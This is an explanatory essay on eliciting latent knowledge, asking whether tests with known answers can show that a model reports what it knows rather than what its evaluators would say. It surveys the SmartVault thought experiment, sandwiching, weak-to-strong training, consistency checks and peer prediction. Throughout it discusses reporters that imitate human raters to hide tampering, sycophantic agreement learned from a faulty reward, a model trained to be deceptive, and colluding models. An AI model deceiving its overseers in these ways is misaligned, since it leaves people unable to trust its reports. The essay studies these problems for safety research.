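# Whether Tests with Known Answers Show How a Model Will Report What No Human Knows

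## The problem, the people involved and the answer key

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI safety research. The aim is to train an AI system to report what it knows, even when the people training it cannot check its answers. Developers train language models largely through human judgement. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its output resembles what those people wrote or preferred. This works well enough while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. It gives much less assurance once a model writes programs that its raters cannot follow, because they are then rating what looks right to them without knowing whether it is.

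Anyone who proposes a remedy has to test it on questions that the raters get wrong, since otherwise the model has no chance to do better than they do. The tester also needs the right answers, so the test has to use facts that somebody already knows or can find out, even though the remedy is meant for facts that nobody knows.

In this literature, the word "know" implies little philosophically. Roughly, a model knows a fact if it uses the information somewhere, for instance to make a correct prediction that would have been wrong without it.

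### A diamond behind a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard account of the problem. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does that. The system is built around a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, scores the predicted footage by how good it would look to a person, and carries out a sequence that scores well.

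The diamond can look safe on camera after it has been stolen. One sequence of actions keeps the thief out, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond but produces equally reassuring footage. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, gives the example of a photograph taped over the lens. The predictor must still have represented the difference somewhere in its computation, since it predicted the footage correctly even for the period when the camera no longer showed the room. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible as far as it goes, but they do not want safety to depend on the owner adding sensors faster than a machine can find ways around them.

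The developers would rather get the answer from the machine, so they add a second output to the predictor. This output, called the reporter, shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones. In the easy cases, a weak AI runs the vault so clumsily that people can study the footage and the AI's actions, tell exactly what happened, including any tampering, and write the training labels. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that people cannot follow.

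### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training. The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. (Christiano had earlier called them the intended policy and the instrumental policy, and the older name still turns up in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*.)

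To show how a direct translator and a human simulator differ internally, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities that describe how they depend on one another. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the person's net has a single variable for the diamond's location. A direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. A human simulator ignores the points and applies the person's own reasoning to the footage and actions alone. In the case of the taped photograph, this leads to the conclusion that the diamond is safe on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real network will be this tidy. They are looking for training methods that work even in the worst case, so a simple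 imaginary case in which a method fails is enough to reject it.

For any training question q, h(q) is the answer that the people give, which is used as the label, and m(q) is the answer that the predictor's information supports. The human simulator outputs h(q), so it matches every label, true or false. The direct translator outputs m(q), so it matches the label whenever h(q) = m(q). If the developers use only questions that people answer correctly, and the predictor has those facts right too, the two reporters agree on every training example and no measure of error on those examples can distinguish them. They disagree when h(q) and m(q) differ, and those are the questions people wanted a reporter for.

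A single wrong label is enough to put the human simulator ahead, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator loses a mark for giving the true answer. Even if every label is correct, the two only tie.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved both halves of this reasoning in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their agents are "robustly capable", meaning that they do as well as possible at their objective under any change in their environment. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that has no preference among such agents may still produce a simulator. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer's verdicts to say whether code is correct. Even if every verdict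 in training is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer, which would show only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to see.

The theorem for error-free training establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. It also assumes this indifference, whereas real training algorithms probably favor some reporters over others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, note that neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training. Translating might be simpler than simulating a whole human reasoner, but it might not be if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, a possibility Christiano and colleagues could not rule out. Argument alone does not establish which reporter a given method will produce, so people run experiments.

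### Labelers, experimenter and answer key

The labelers are the people or weaker models whose answers help train the system under test. The experimenter runs the test and must have answers that the labelers lack. The experimenter grades the system against an answer key, which can be an expert's verdict, a record, a later event, or a mechanical check such as running a program.

The vault report describes an earlier, similar arrangement. A trusted person operates the machinery and tries to fool colleagues who watch the footage. The operator chose the trick and knows what happened, so the operator's answers replace the watchers' answers as labels. A reporter that imitates the watchers now scores worse. Christiano and colleagues found a way this could still fail. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of if they looked. The operator exploits one of them, and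 a watcher thinks of three others. A reporter could imitate a tireless watcher who checks all hundred. It would agree with the operator wherever the direct translator does, but it would reason only with ideas people already have, so it would miss an attack that relies on something no person understands.

The operator's answers go into training, but an experimenter has to keep the answer key out of it. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a design with this separation, called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group trains the model, using whatever tools help, and the experimenter checks whether the result matches the judgement of the more capable group. Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, seemed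 to have absorbed more about symptoms and remedies than the strangers who answer questions on Reddit, but it tended to write like one of them. When a reader insisted that no data from the experts should enter training, Cotra agreed and wished that she had stressed this more.

The answer key can be very simple. Harris and colleagues introduce their training method with the direct translator and the human simulator, and then test it partly on one-digit addition. The model sees a sum and a user's proposed answer, and says whether the answer is correct. The training reward is deliberately faulty, because it rewards the model for agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. Harris and colleagues stated in each training prompt how suggestible the model's evaluator was, and after training they asked the model to answer for an evaluator who could not be swayed. Average accuracy rose to 73.8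 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for a model trained without these descriptions, although in three of the nine training runs the model never lost the habit of agreeing. In this test the faulty reward stands in for the labeler, and arithmetic supplies a key that anyone can check. The result is much less clear evidence about a model whose answers nobody could check.

### The empty cell

In 2021 Paul Christiano, first author of the vault report, also proposed an experiment that was possible with the language models of the time. It starts with a model that has learned to predict English and French text without a large collection of translations. The goal is to have it answer questions in English about French sentences. The model already uses the tone of a French sentence to predict what comes next, so it has that information in some form.

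The imagined labelers speak no French. They can check an answer about grammar with a textbook and the meaning of a word in its sentence with a dictionary, but they cannot judge whether the speaker sounds angry or sad. The developers therefore train the model on grammar and definitions and give it no labels for tone. Bilingual speakers can stand in for the labelers during training, marking only grammar and definitions, and then grade the model's answers about tone at the end. Christiano drew the plan as a grid.

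| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses it to predict text | yes | yes | yes |
| The model answers questions about it accurately | yes | yes | ? |

Training establishes five of the six cells, and the experiment tests whether the sixth follows from that training. The top row distinguishes this from an ordinary test of whether a model can handle new material, because the model has and uses the relevant skill in all three columns. A bad answer about tone therefore suggests a fault in the reporting.

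It only suggests one, because a model might fail for more ordinary reasons. Readers of the proposal pointed out that the model may not have learned what people mean by "tone", in which case labels for tone would teach it something new as well as draw out what it had already learned. Christiano accepted that the results would take careful work to interpret. Because one subject may be harder than another, he already preferred to compare two models on the same subject, one trained with labels for it and one without.

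Christiano doubted that the plain version would succeed. He had more hope for a version in which labelers also reject clearly irrelevant answers about tone. Asked whether an author is angry or sad, a model might reply with the dictionary meaning of a phrase, and a labeler who knows no French can see that this does not answer the question. Such checks remove models whose answers are obviously bad and leave those that either tell the truth or give convincing false answers. One critic expected such training to reduce the share of wrong answers but not eliminate them, and to make the remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano thought that strict enough checks might make the truth the easiest answer for a model to give.

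The small number of columns was deliberate. Machine learning usually generalises from a great many similar examples, but the situation that concerned Christiano has only a few steps. People answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. They get some wrong even when they are careful, though a very thorough analysis would catch the error, and there are others they never get right. Christiano wrote of the last cell in that real case that "we won't be able to tell if our model answers questions honestly". In the French experiment, bilingual people make it possible to fill the last cell. He also worried that the experiment might be too easy, because honest talk about French sentences is common in the text that such models learn from.

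### A small model in the labelers' place

Human labelers are slow, and it is hard to find people with exactly the right gaps in their knowledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small language model in place of human labelers. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, which produced a mediocre supervisor, and collected its predictions on new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those predictions, errors included. Finally, they trained the larger model on the correct answers instead. Its score after this training is the strong ceiling, a proxy for the larger model's full ability on the task.

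The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of the questions right, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student gets 75 percent. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with poor labels as it would have with perfect ones. A student that copied its supervisor on every question would have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of 0, and Burns and colleagues identify that outcome with the human simulator. But a student can also have a PGR near 0 if it makes different mistakes from its supervisor's.

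Friedl and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which is true, from an honest one, which gives whatever the model itself considers most probable. An answer key measures only truthfulness. When a student gets a question wrong, the key does not show whether the student lacked the fact or knew it and reported something else. The ceiling gives some evidence about which happened. If the same model scores 75 percent without training on correct answers and 90 percent with it, ignorance is a less likely explanation for the lower score, though some of the difference may be skill that the model learned from the correct answers.

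Burns and colleagues tested this design on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, though how much better varied a great deal with the task.

Burns and colleagues also measured how much access to the correct answers helps. A student that trains for too long on poor labels starts to learn its supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. They call this cheating, since nobody supervising a superhuman model would know when to stop. Subtler help from the correct answers is hard to avoid, and they checked their methods against those answers many times during development. As a precaution, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

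Measuring each of the three accuracies in the formula requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these will not be available for tasks beyond human evaluation, so nobody will be able to calculate a PGR for those tasks.

### Four kinds of question

It helps to sort questions by who or what could grade the answers. The labelers can answer some themselves, such as whether a French verb has the right ending. The experimenter can answer others that the labelers can't, such as whether the speaker of a French sentence sounds angry, and plenty of other people could also tell them that.

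A record, a later event or a mechanical check can also grade answers to some questions that no person can answer. Cotra mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. It probably makes moves that the best players could not reliably recognise as good, but the rules of Go still determine who won. Such a check can be narrow, though. A win is evidence that the moves were strong, but it would not show whether the program's explanation of why they were strong was correct, if it could give one.

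Some questions have answers that nothing can check. The vault report describes an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a fact about transistors, under conditions that look innocuous and by physical principles that people do not understand. Suppose that no later event reveals the theft. Whether the diamond is still in the room is a simple question with a true answer, and the AI that planned the attack has that answer. But the footage shows a diamond, and no person or instrument can show that the real one is gone.

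A question can move from one group to another. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check this by observation until September 1846, when Johann Gottfried Galle found the planet by telescope about one degree from its calculated position. Whether a question is ungradeable therefore depends on the date and the instruments available.

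A gradeable gap is a set of questions that have an answer key and that the model can answer but the labelers cannot. Questions about French tone can form one, as can questions about which Go move wins. Knowledge no human holds is anything a model can get right that no person knows at the time, including the strongest Go moves and the transistor attack. Transfer here means drawing a conclusion about knowledge no human holds from a result on a gradeable gap. Suppose a training method gets a model to describe tone correctly, although its labelers could not, and to pick winning moves that no player would have endorsed. The question is whether that record is a good reason to believe the model when it reports that the diamond is still in the vault.

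## The argument that no gradeable test can settle the question

A short argument concludes that such a record could never be enough, however long it grew:

1. To show decisively that a model answers a question truthfully, an experimenter has to compare its answer with an answer key.
2. If there is an answer key, some human already has the answer.
3. A reporter that always says what the best-informed human would say therefore passes every such test.
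4. So passing cannot show that a model will report what no human knows.

The argument depends on the best-human simulator, a more capable version of the human simulator that answers as the most knowledgeable person would. A reporter that copies its labelers fails a sandwiching test when the experimenter asks something the labelers get wrong, but a best-human simulator gets those questions right.

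Christiano and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of reporter. It could match their imaginary operator's answers by simulating a tireless watcher, so they gave the operator AI assistants that automate science by making observations, testing hypotheses and explaining the results. The operator could then stage break-ins that no unaided person would have thought of. A reporter that reasons with the ideas people had before this help would get some of these wrong, but one that reasons with the best understanding people could reach with it would still pass.

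Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that the assistants were honest and worked well. They still expected some of the predictor's knowledge to stay out of reach, because explaining it might take too much effort. A network acquires its knowledge through gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and nothing guarantees that people can acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Their example is a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It might be far easier to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

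A best-human simulator would pass whether or not the training labels include the experimenter's answers, though including them affects how likely training is to produce such a simulator.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model has the true answers to 100 questions. The labelers are right about 60 of them and wrong about the other 40. Of those 40, only the experimenter can answer 30, and even the best-informed person would be wrong about the last 10. The experimenter thinks training has produced one of three reporters and gives each a probability before the test.

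| Reporter | Probability before | 60 labeler questions | 30 experimenter questions | 10 questions no person can answer | Probability after a perfect score on 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler simulator | 0.5 | right | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Best-human simulator | 0.25 | right | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| Direct translator | 0.25 | right | right | right | 0.5 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For each reporter, the experimenter multiplies the starting probability by the chance that this reporter would get a perfect score, then divides by the total for all three. For the direct translator this gives

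(0.25 × 1) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.5.

The test was worth running because it ruled out the most likely of the three reporters and doubled the probability of the direct translator. The experimenter should now expect five of the last ten answers to be right, on average, up from two and a half before the test. But another thousand gradeable questions would add no information, because both remaining reporters would answer all of them correctly.

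The experimenter ends with even odds because they started with even odds. An experimenter who started with prior probabilities of 0.45 for the direct translator and 0.05 for the best-human simulator would be 90 percent confident in the translator after the same test. The argument shows that a perfect score doesn't change the ratio between these probabilities, but it gives no reason to think that the ratio is one to one.

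The calculation also assumes that the best-human simulator never makes mistakes. If it got one in twenty of the experimenter's questions wrong, it would have about a 21 percent chance of answering all 30 correctly, and the probability of the direct translator would rise to about 82 percent. Christiano and colleagues exclude such mistakes in their worst case, where the simulator fails to notice a trick only if the predictor missed it too, but a real network may not imitate experts that well.

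### Testing without an answer key

Some tests need no answer key, which casts doubt on the first premise. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. A model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check does not show which. In general, the experimenter finds inputs whose true answers must be related in a certain way and looks for cases where the model's answers are not.

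Fluri and colleagues tried this on chess, where programs already play better than any person and nobody can reliably grade a single evaluation. One such program, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its rating should hardly change when a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends. Across 400,000 positions, the rating shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.2 percent of cases after a recommended move and in 0.05 percent after a forced move. A few shifts were far larger. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 percent to zero after its own recommended move, which even a novice could recognise as a sign of error.

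Language models failed more often. In 10.9 percent of question pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. In a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo denied a suspect bail but approved it after the experimenters made the suspect's criminal record worse in 78 of 1,560 cases.

These checks found real errors without an answer key, but passing them is much weaker evidence. Fluri and colleagues caution that finding no errors does not show that there are none. They also found that success on one check may not extend to another. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of serious failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent on opposites but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on reworded questions.

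A best-human simulator has no obvious reason to fail consistency checks, since well-informed people can hold consistent views that are false. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter can always find some set of false answers that looks consistent to the people checking. They reason that consistency alone would otherwise be enough to determine the truth, whereas people also rely on judgements such as preferring simple explanations that have worked before. Finding a consistent set of false answers might take a lot of computation, though. If the checks compare randomly chosen situations, the reporter cannot tell in advance which other answers it will have to match, and passing may take the least computation if it tells the truth. Christiano and colleagues left this possibility open. If it holds, consistency checks would be most useful during training, because they would make training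 more likely to produce a direct translator.

Christiano proposed the French experiment in the post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. In the discussion of that post, he described a case where passing a check would prove more. If an answer follows from several smaller answers by a fixed rule, and the smaller answers are correct, then an answer consistent with them must be correct too. The critic he was debating agreed but thought such cases were rare, because the smaller answers seldom determine the larger one. And where people know both the rule and the smaller answers, they can work out the larger one themselves.

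Another approach without an answer key is to measure how much a reporter's answers vary. For the same reassuring footage, a human simulator always gives the same answer, while a direct translator can give different ones. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward variety for this reason, and a reporter that would defeat it. This reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, picks one of the situations that would fit the footage at random, and describes it. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward but are unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

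Peer prediction is more ambitious, because it is meant to identify good answers as well as bad ones. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this older idea from economics to language models. In a presentation of the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does the smaller circle rotate? The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. The puzzle appeared in 1982 in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with the wrong official answer. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, but someone who believes it is three is unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. An outsider could therefore identify the better-informed person by comparing their predictions, even when the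 official answer is wrong.

In the version for language models, an "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without any help and then after seeing a second model's answer. The second model scores

log(probability after) − log(probability before).

If a model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the model scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1, the model scores about −0.7. Nobody has to know which answer is true, and the expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

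Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models share prior beliefs, it is an equilibrium for all of them to answer honestly, meaning that no model can expect to gain by changing its behaviour alone. No other equilibrium gives the models higher expected scores. An approximate version of this result holds when prior beliefs differ, provided the pool of models is large and their beliefs vary only within limits. In one experiment, they started with an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. Training it on peer prediction scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. When they instead asked a language model to judge the answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

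This is more than a search for failures, but it does not refute the first premise. Qiu and colleagues knew that training had made the model more truthful because they measured its accuracy on questions with known answers. For questions that nobody can answer, they would have to rely on the theorem's assumptions or on those results carrying over.

The scoring rule also gives a participant nothing for reporting knowledge that has no bearing on what the others will say, a weakness that matters especially for knowledge no human holds. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the risk that participants will collude. They suggest a large and varied pool of participants to address both problems, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. If several advanced models had the same knowledge, their reports might earn rewards by helping to predict one another. But their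 answers would also help to predict one another if they all gave the best human's answer and the expert could not foresee that answer.

### Keys that no human supplies

The second premise is false as stated. In cases like Go and Neptune, no human knew the answer at the time of the prediction, but an answer key exists, and a best-human simulator could fail the test.

A defender of the argument can repair it by replacing the rival reporter with one that tells the truth whenever somebody will be able to check, and otherwise says what the best-informed human would say. This reporter passes every test that anyone can run, so the conclusion still follows. But it is much more complicated than the original best-human simulator, which needs only a good model of people. The new reporter must also know the truth and be able to tell which questions can ever be checked, so the defender has more to explain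 about why training would produce it.

### Why stop where human knowledge stops?

Even the simpler best-human simulator needs an explanation of why it would go beyond what its labelers know but stop where expert knowledge ends. In the example of the hundred questions, the training labels cover only what the labelers know. A reporter that gets the next 30 questions right has already gone beyond them, and nothing in the labels marks the limit of expert knowledge.

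TurnTrout, the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner, considered a similar objection to his proposal that an AI do part of its thinking inside a simulated human mind, so that it would have to translate its knowledge into human terms to predict well. A reader suggested that the AI might learn to translate accurately only when a human could understand the situation. TurnTrout replied that this rule amounts to checking whether a situation resembles the training data, since people understood everything in that data. He thought a network was unlikely to learn this. The rule would be even less of a threat in a sandwiching test, because the training data end where the labelers' knowledge ends. A reporter that stopped translating accurately at that point would fail on the experimenter's 30 questions.

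But a reporter can go wrong without any such switch. Evan Hubinger, another AI researcher, suggested one that predicts and reports what many additional, imaginary cameras would show. TurnTrout accepted this as a real counterexample. The reporter would be right about everything the extra cameras could reveal, including much that the labelers missed, but wrong when a thief's trick would have fooled those cameras too. It could therefore pass the 30 questions and fail the 10, even though nothing in its design refers to the limits of human knowledge.

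Training might also favor imitating people. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that an AI whose main job involves predicting people already has the machinery for it. The AI might still have to build the machinery for translating its own thoughts. If the text it learned from included expert answers, it may be able to imitate experts as easily as labelers.

The predictor's size might also matter. Christiano and colleagues note that the complexity of a human simulator depends on how people think, which stays the same as the predictor grows, whereas a direct translator may become more complex. If the predictor represented a room in terms of atoms, the translator would have to identify people from those atoms before it could count them, and a predictor that used quantum fields would add another layer. Translation could therefore be simpler than imitation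 in the small models that researchers test today but more complex in a larger successor. However, the translator is faster because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not establish which consideration would matter more.

All of these points concern what training tends to produce, which the original argument doesn't cover but experiments can investigate. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed finding out what determines whether honest reporting carries over to new questions, then checking whether questions that humans can't answer differ in those respects. For example, researchers could train a model on sentences an eighth-grader could read and test it on college-level ones, or train it on two languages and test it on a third. They could also use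 technical language that most bilingual people don't know.

If failures in these experiments became more common as the sentences became more difficult, researchers could ask whether the ungradeable questions are unusually difficult, which they might be able to estimate without knowing the answers. If the failures instead matched the limits of what some group of people could have said, that would be evidence for a simulator. Either result would change the starting probabilities in the example. If the evidence made a direct translator three times as likely as a best-human simulator, the same perfect score on 90 questions would justify 75 percent confidence in the translator.

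In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result in the French experiment at perhaps 50 percent, and the critic in the discussion thought a negative result more than 80 percent likely. Both treated the outcome as an open empirical question. But researchers will learn about the causes of honest reporting only from questions they can grade, and they will have to assume that the same causes operate on questions they can't.

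### The extrapolator's circle

Other sciences have long had to make this kind of assumption. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel examined how researchers carry a causal finding from a population they can study to one they can't. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People with more exposure to them get more cancer, but that correlation could have another cause, and an experiment on humans would be unethical. Researchers therefore have to work out whether humans are more like rats or mice in this respect.

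Steel called this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott asks what entitles researchers to extrapolate from rats if they have not done the necessary tests on humans, and why they need the rats if they have. Here, the gradeable questions correspond to the rats and the ungradeable ones to the humans.

One response is to assume that a finding carries over to new cases unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Steel called this simple induction. Trott objects that it makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, since they then know of the fewest differences between the tested cases and the new ones.

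Steel's own solution, which he called comparative process tracing, was to compare the mechanism in the two populations at the stages where it is most likely to differ. The body breaks down aflatoxins in two phases. Phase one is similar in mice, rats and humans, but in phase two mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In live rats, the product binds to DNA in the liver, and the affected cells have an unusual number of mutations of a particular type. Researchers found the same type of mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without having traced the whole path from exposure to cancer in a living person. Sometimes comparing a single late stage is enough, because if any earlier difference would have to show up there and none does, the earlier stages are probably similar too.

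Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, also gave mechanisms a central role, but held that whether a finding carries over remains an empirical hypothesis. Steel thought this did not remove the circularity, because researchers use a stand-in when they cannot test the hypothesis directly. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sympathised with both but noted that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so evidence about effects may not identify the mechanism. She added that doctors apply the results of drug trials to new patients without comparing mechanisms. Trott adds that the method may not work as well outside the aflatoxin case, especially in the social sciences, where mechanisms are harder to define and less stable.

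Patients in a good drug trial resemble many of the people who later take the drug, and doctors can see whether those people recover. The ten ungradeable questions, however, are not a random sample of the hundred, and nobody will find out how the model did on them, so drug trials are not a good precedent for trusting a model on its record alone.

Steel also warned that acting on a finding can make it false. He cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first almost everyone was better off. Then landowners needed to harvest quickly, so they began renting machines, which reduced the wages of poorer villagers and ended customs that had supported them. Relying on a reporter because it tested well could similarly make the test result misleading. An experimenter tests the reporter on a fixed set of questions, but the SmartVault would search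 through many plans for one that the reporter reports as safe. That search could turn up the rare plans about which the reporter is wrong, so its accuracy in the test might be a poor guide to its accuracy in use.

To apply Steel's method to a reporter, researchers would compare the computation behind its answers on gradeable and ungradeable questions. They could do this without knowing whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at which steps of the predictor's computation the reporter depends on. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show. A direct translator can answer from the earlier step, whereas a human simulator seems to need the predicted footage. They therefore considered penalizing reporters that depend on the later steps.

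They also found a case in which this comparison would mislead. Suppose that a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever detect it. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering will succeed, that result guarantees that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet computed whether the thief takes it. A reporter that gives the human answer could therefore use an even earlier step than the direct translator, which needs the later result.

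## Answers that were already in the training text

Steel advised comparing two populations at the stage where they are most likely to differ. For gradeable and ungradeable questions, one such stage is a language model's training text. An experimenter usually has an answer because somebody worked it out and wrote it down, and a model trained on much of the internet may have read it too, but nobody has written down an answer that no human knows. A method that only gets models to repeat what they have read could therefore score well on many gradeable gaps and still fail to get models to report what no human knows.

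### Reading the answer and reading how to answer

Christiano's biggest concern about running his French experiment on language models was that a model might describe tone honestly just because honest description is the usual pattern in its training text, which contains few convincing false answers about French sentences. The model would not have that pattern to follow on subjects where no human has ever given an honest answer. He still thought the experiment was worth running, and meant to return to the problem if the first results were good.

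Training text may contain the answer to a test question, if somebody once discussed that very sentence. It may also contain examples of people truthfully answering questions of the same kind, and a model can still learn from these when the answers to the test are hidden.

Burns and colleagues listed the same problem among the main weaknesses of their weak-to-strong design and called it pretraining leakage. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They thought it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their 22 language tasks, had appeared in some form in the pretraining data. A superhuman model might instead learn through trial and error or by finding patterns in raw data. They suspected that such knowledge would be harder to draw out, which would make their results too optimistic.

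The amount of leakage probably differed between tasks. For chess, the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. These games record the moves people played, but the test puzzles ask for the best move, so the data did not necessarily contain the solutions. For the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the replies without the preferences, which improved PGR by about 10 to 20 percent. They acknowledged that this step could also leak information, because humans or stronger models may have written some of the replies.

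Burns and colleagues also expected leakage to inflate the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of labelled examples before a question and lets the model continue the text, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. With five correctly labelled examples, prompting the largest models worked about as well as fine-tuning them on many of the language tasks. A prompted model continues the text in a likely way, which should work especially well when its training text contained many similar questions followed by their answers. Fine-tuning rewards whatever matches the label, regardless of where the model got the information. Burns and colleagues did not test this expectation. If it is right, success with prompting is weaker evidence than success with fine-tuning about how a model will report what no human knows.

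### Images without labels

One of their experiments avoids the problem of leaked answers because the two student networks were pretrained with DINO, a method for learning to represent images without labels. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying images. It correctly classifies 56.6 percent of the test photographs, which came from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection.

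Burns and colleagues froze each DINO network and trained only a linear probe, a single layer that turns the network's internal representation into a choice of category. They trained the probe on AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. As a ceiling for comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on correct labels.

| DINO network | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
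|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |

For ViT-B/8, the calculation is

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.415.

ResNet-50 gained 4.1 points over AlexNet and ViT-B/8 gained 7.6, but ResNet-50 had a much smaller gap to close and recovered a larger share of it. The ViT-B/8 student fell 10.7 points short of what its representation could support, a larger shortfall than ResNet-50's.

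So a student can do better than its supervisor without having read the answers, and weak-to-strong gains cannot all come from recall. But the categories are still human ones, and people took the photographs, usually of things they had names for, so a network that learns to group photographs by appearance may arrive at something close to human categories anyway. AlexNet's labels also cover the same categories as the test and are right more than half the time, whereas Christiano's labelers would have given no labels for tone. Because a DINO network has read nothing, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model could also imitate what people say.

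Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined how a student's gains over its weaker supervisor depend on pretraining. They used 154 snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. From each snapshot, they trained a student on a smaller model's judgements of which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. Students only began to beat their supervisors when built on snapshots from after the earliest stage of pretraining, and the gains later levelled off. A student's success correlated more strongly with how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from its snapshot than with how well the snapshot predicted text. In one comparison, probe accuracy accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in students' success.

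Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a related result for two-layer networks. When a weak model that specialises in one task supervises a suitably pretrained strong model, the strong model learns the task efficiently by using what it has already learned, and keeps its other abilities.

Both results fit the idea that weak labels pick out something the model already learned in pretraining, but they don't show what it learned. A late snapshot was trained on more opinions about what makes a reply helpful, and it also has better general representations of language. Researchers could separate these two explanations by pretraining a pair of models on text that differs only in whether it contains answers to the test questions. The DINO result suggests that good representations would account for at least part of the gain.

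### Asking a game player about the board

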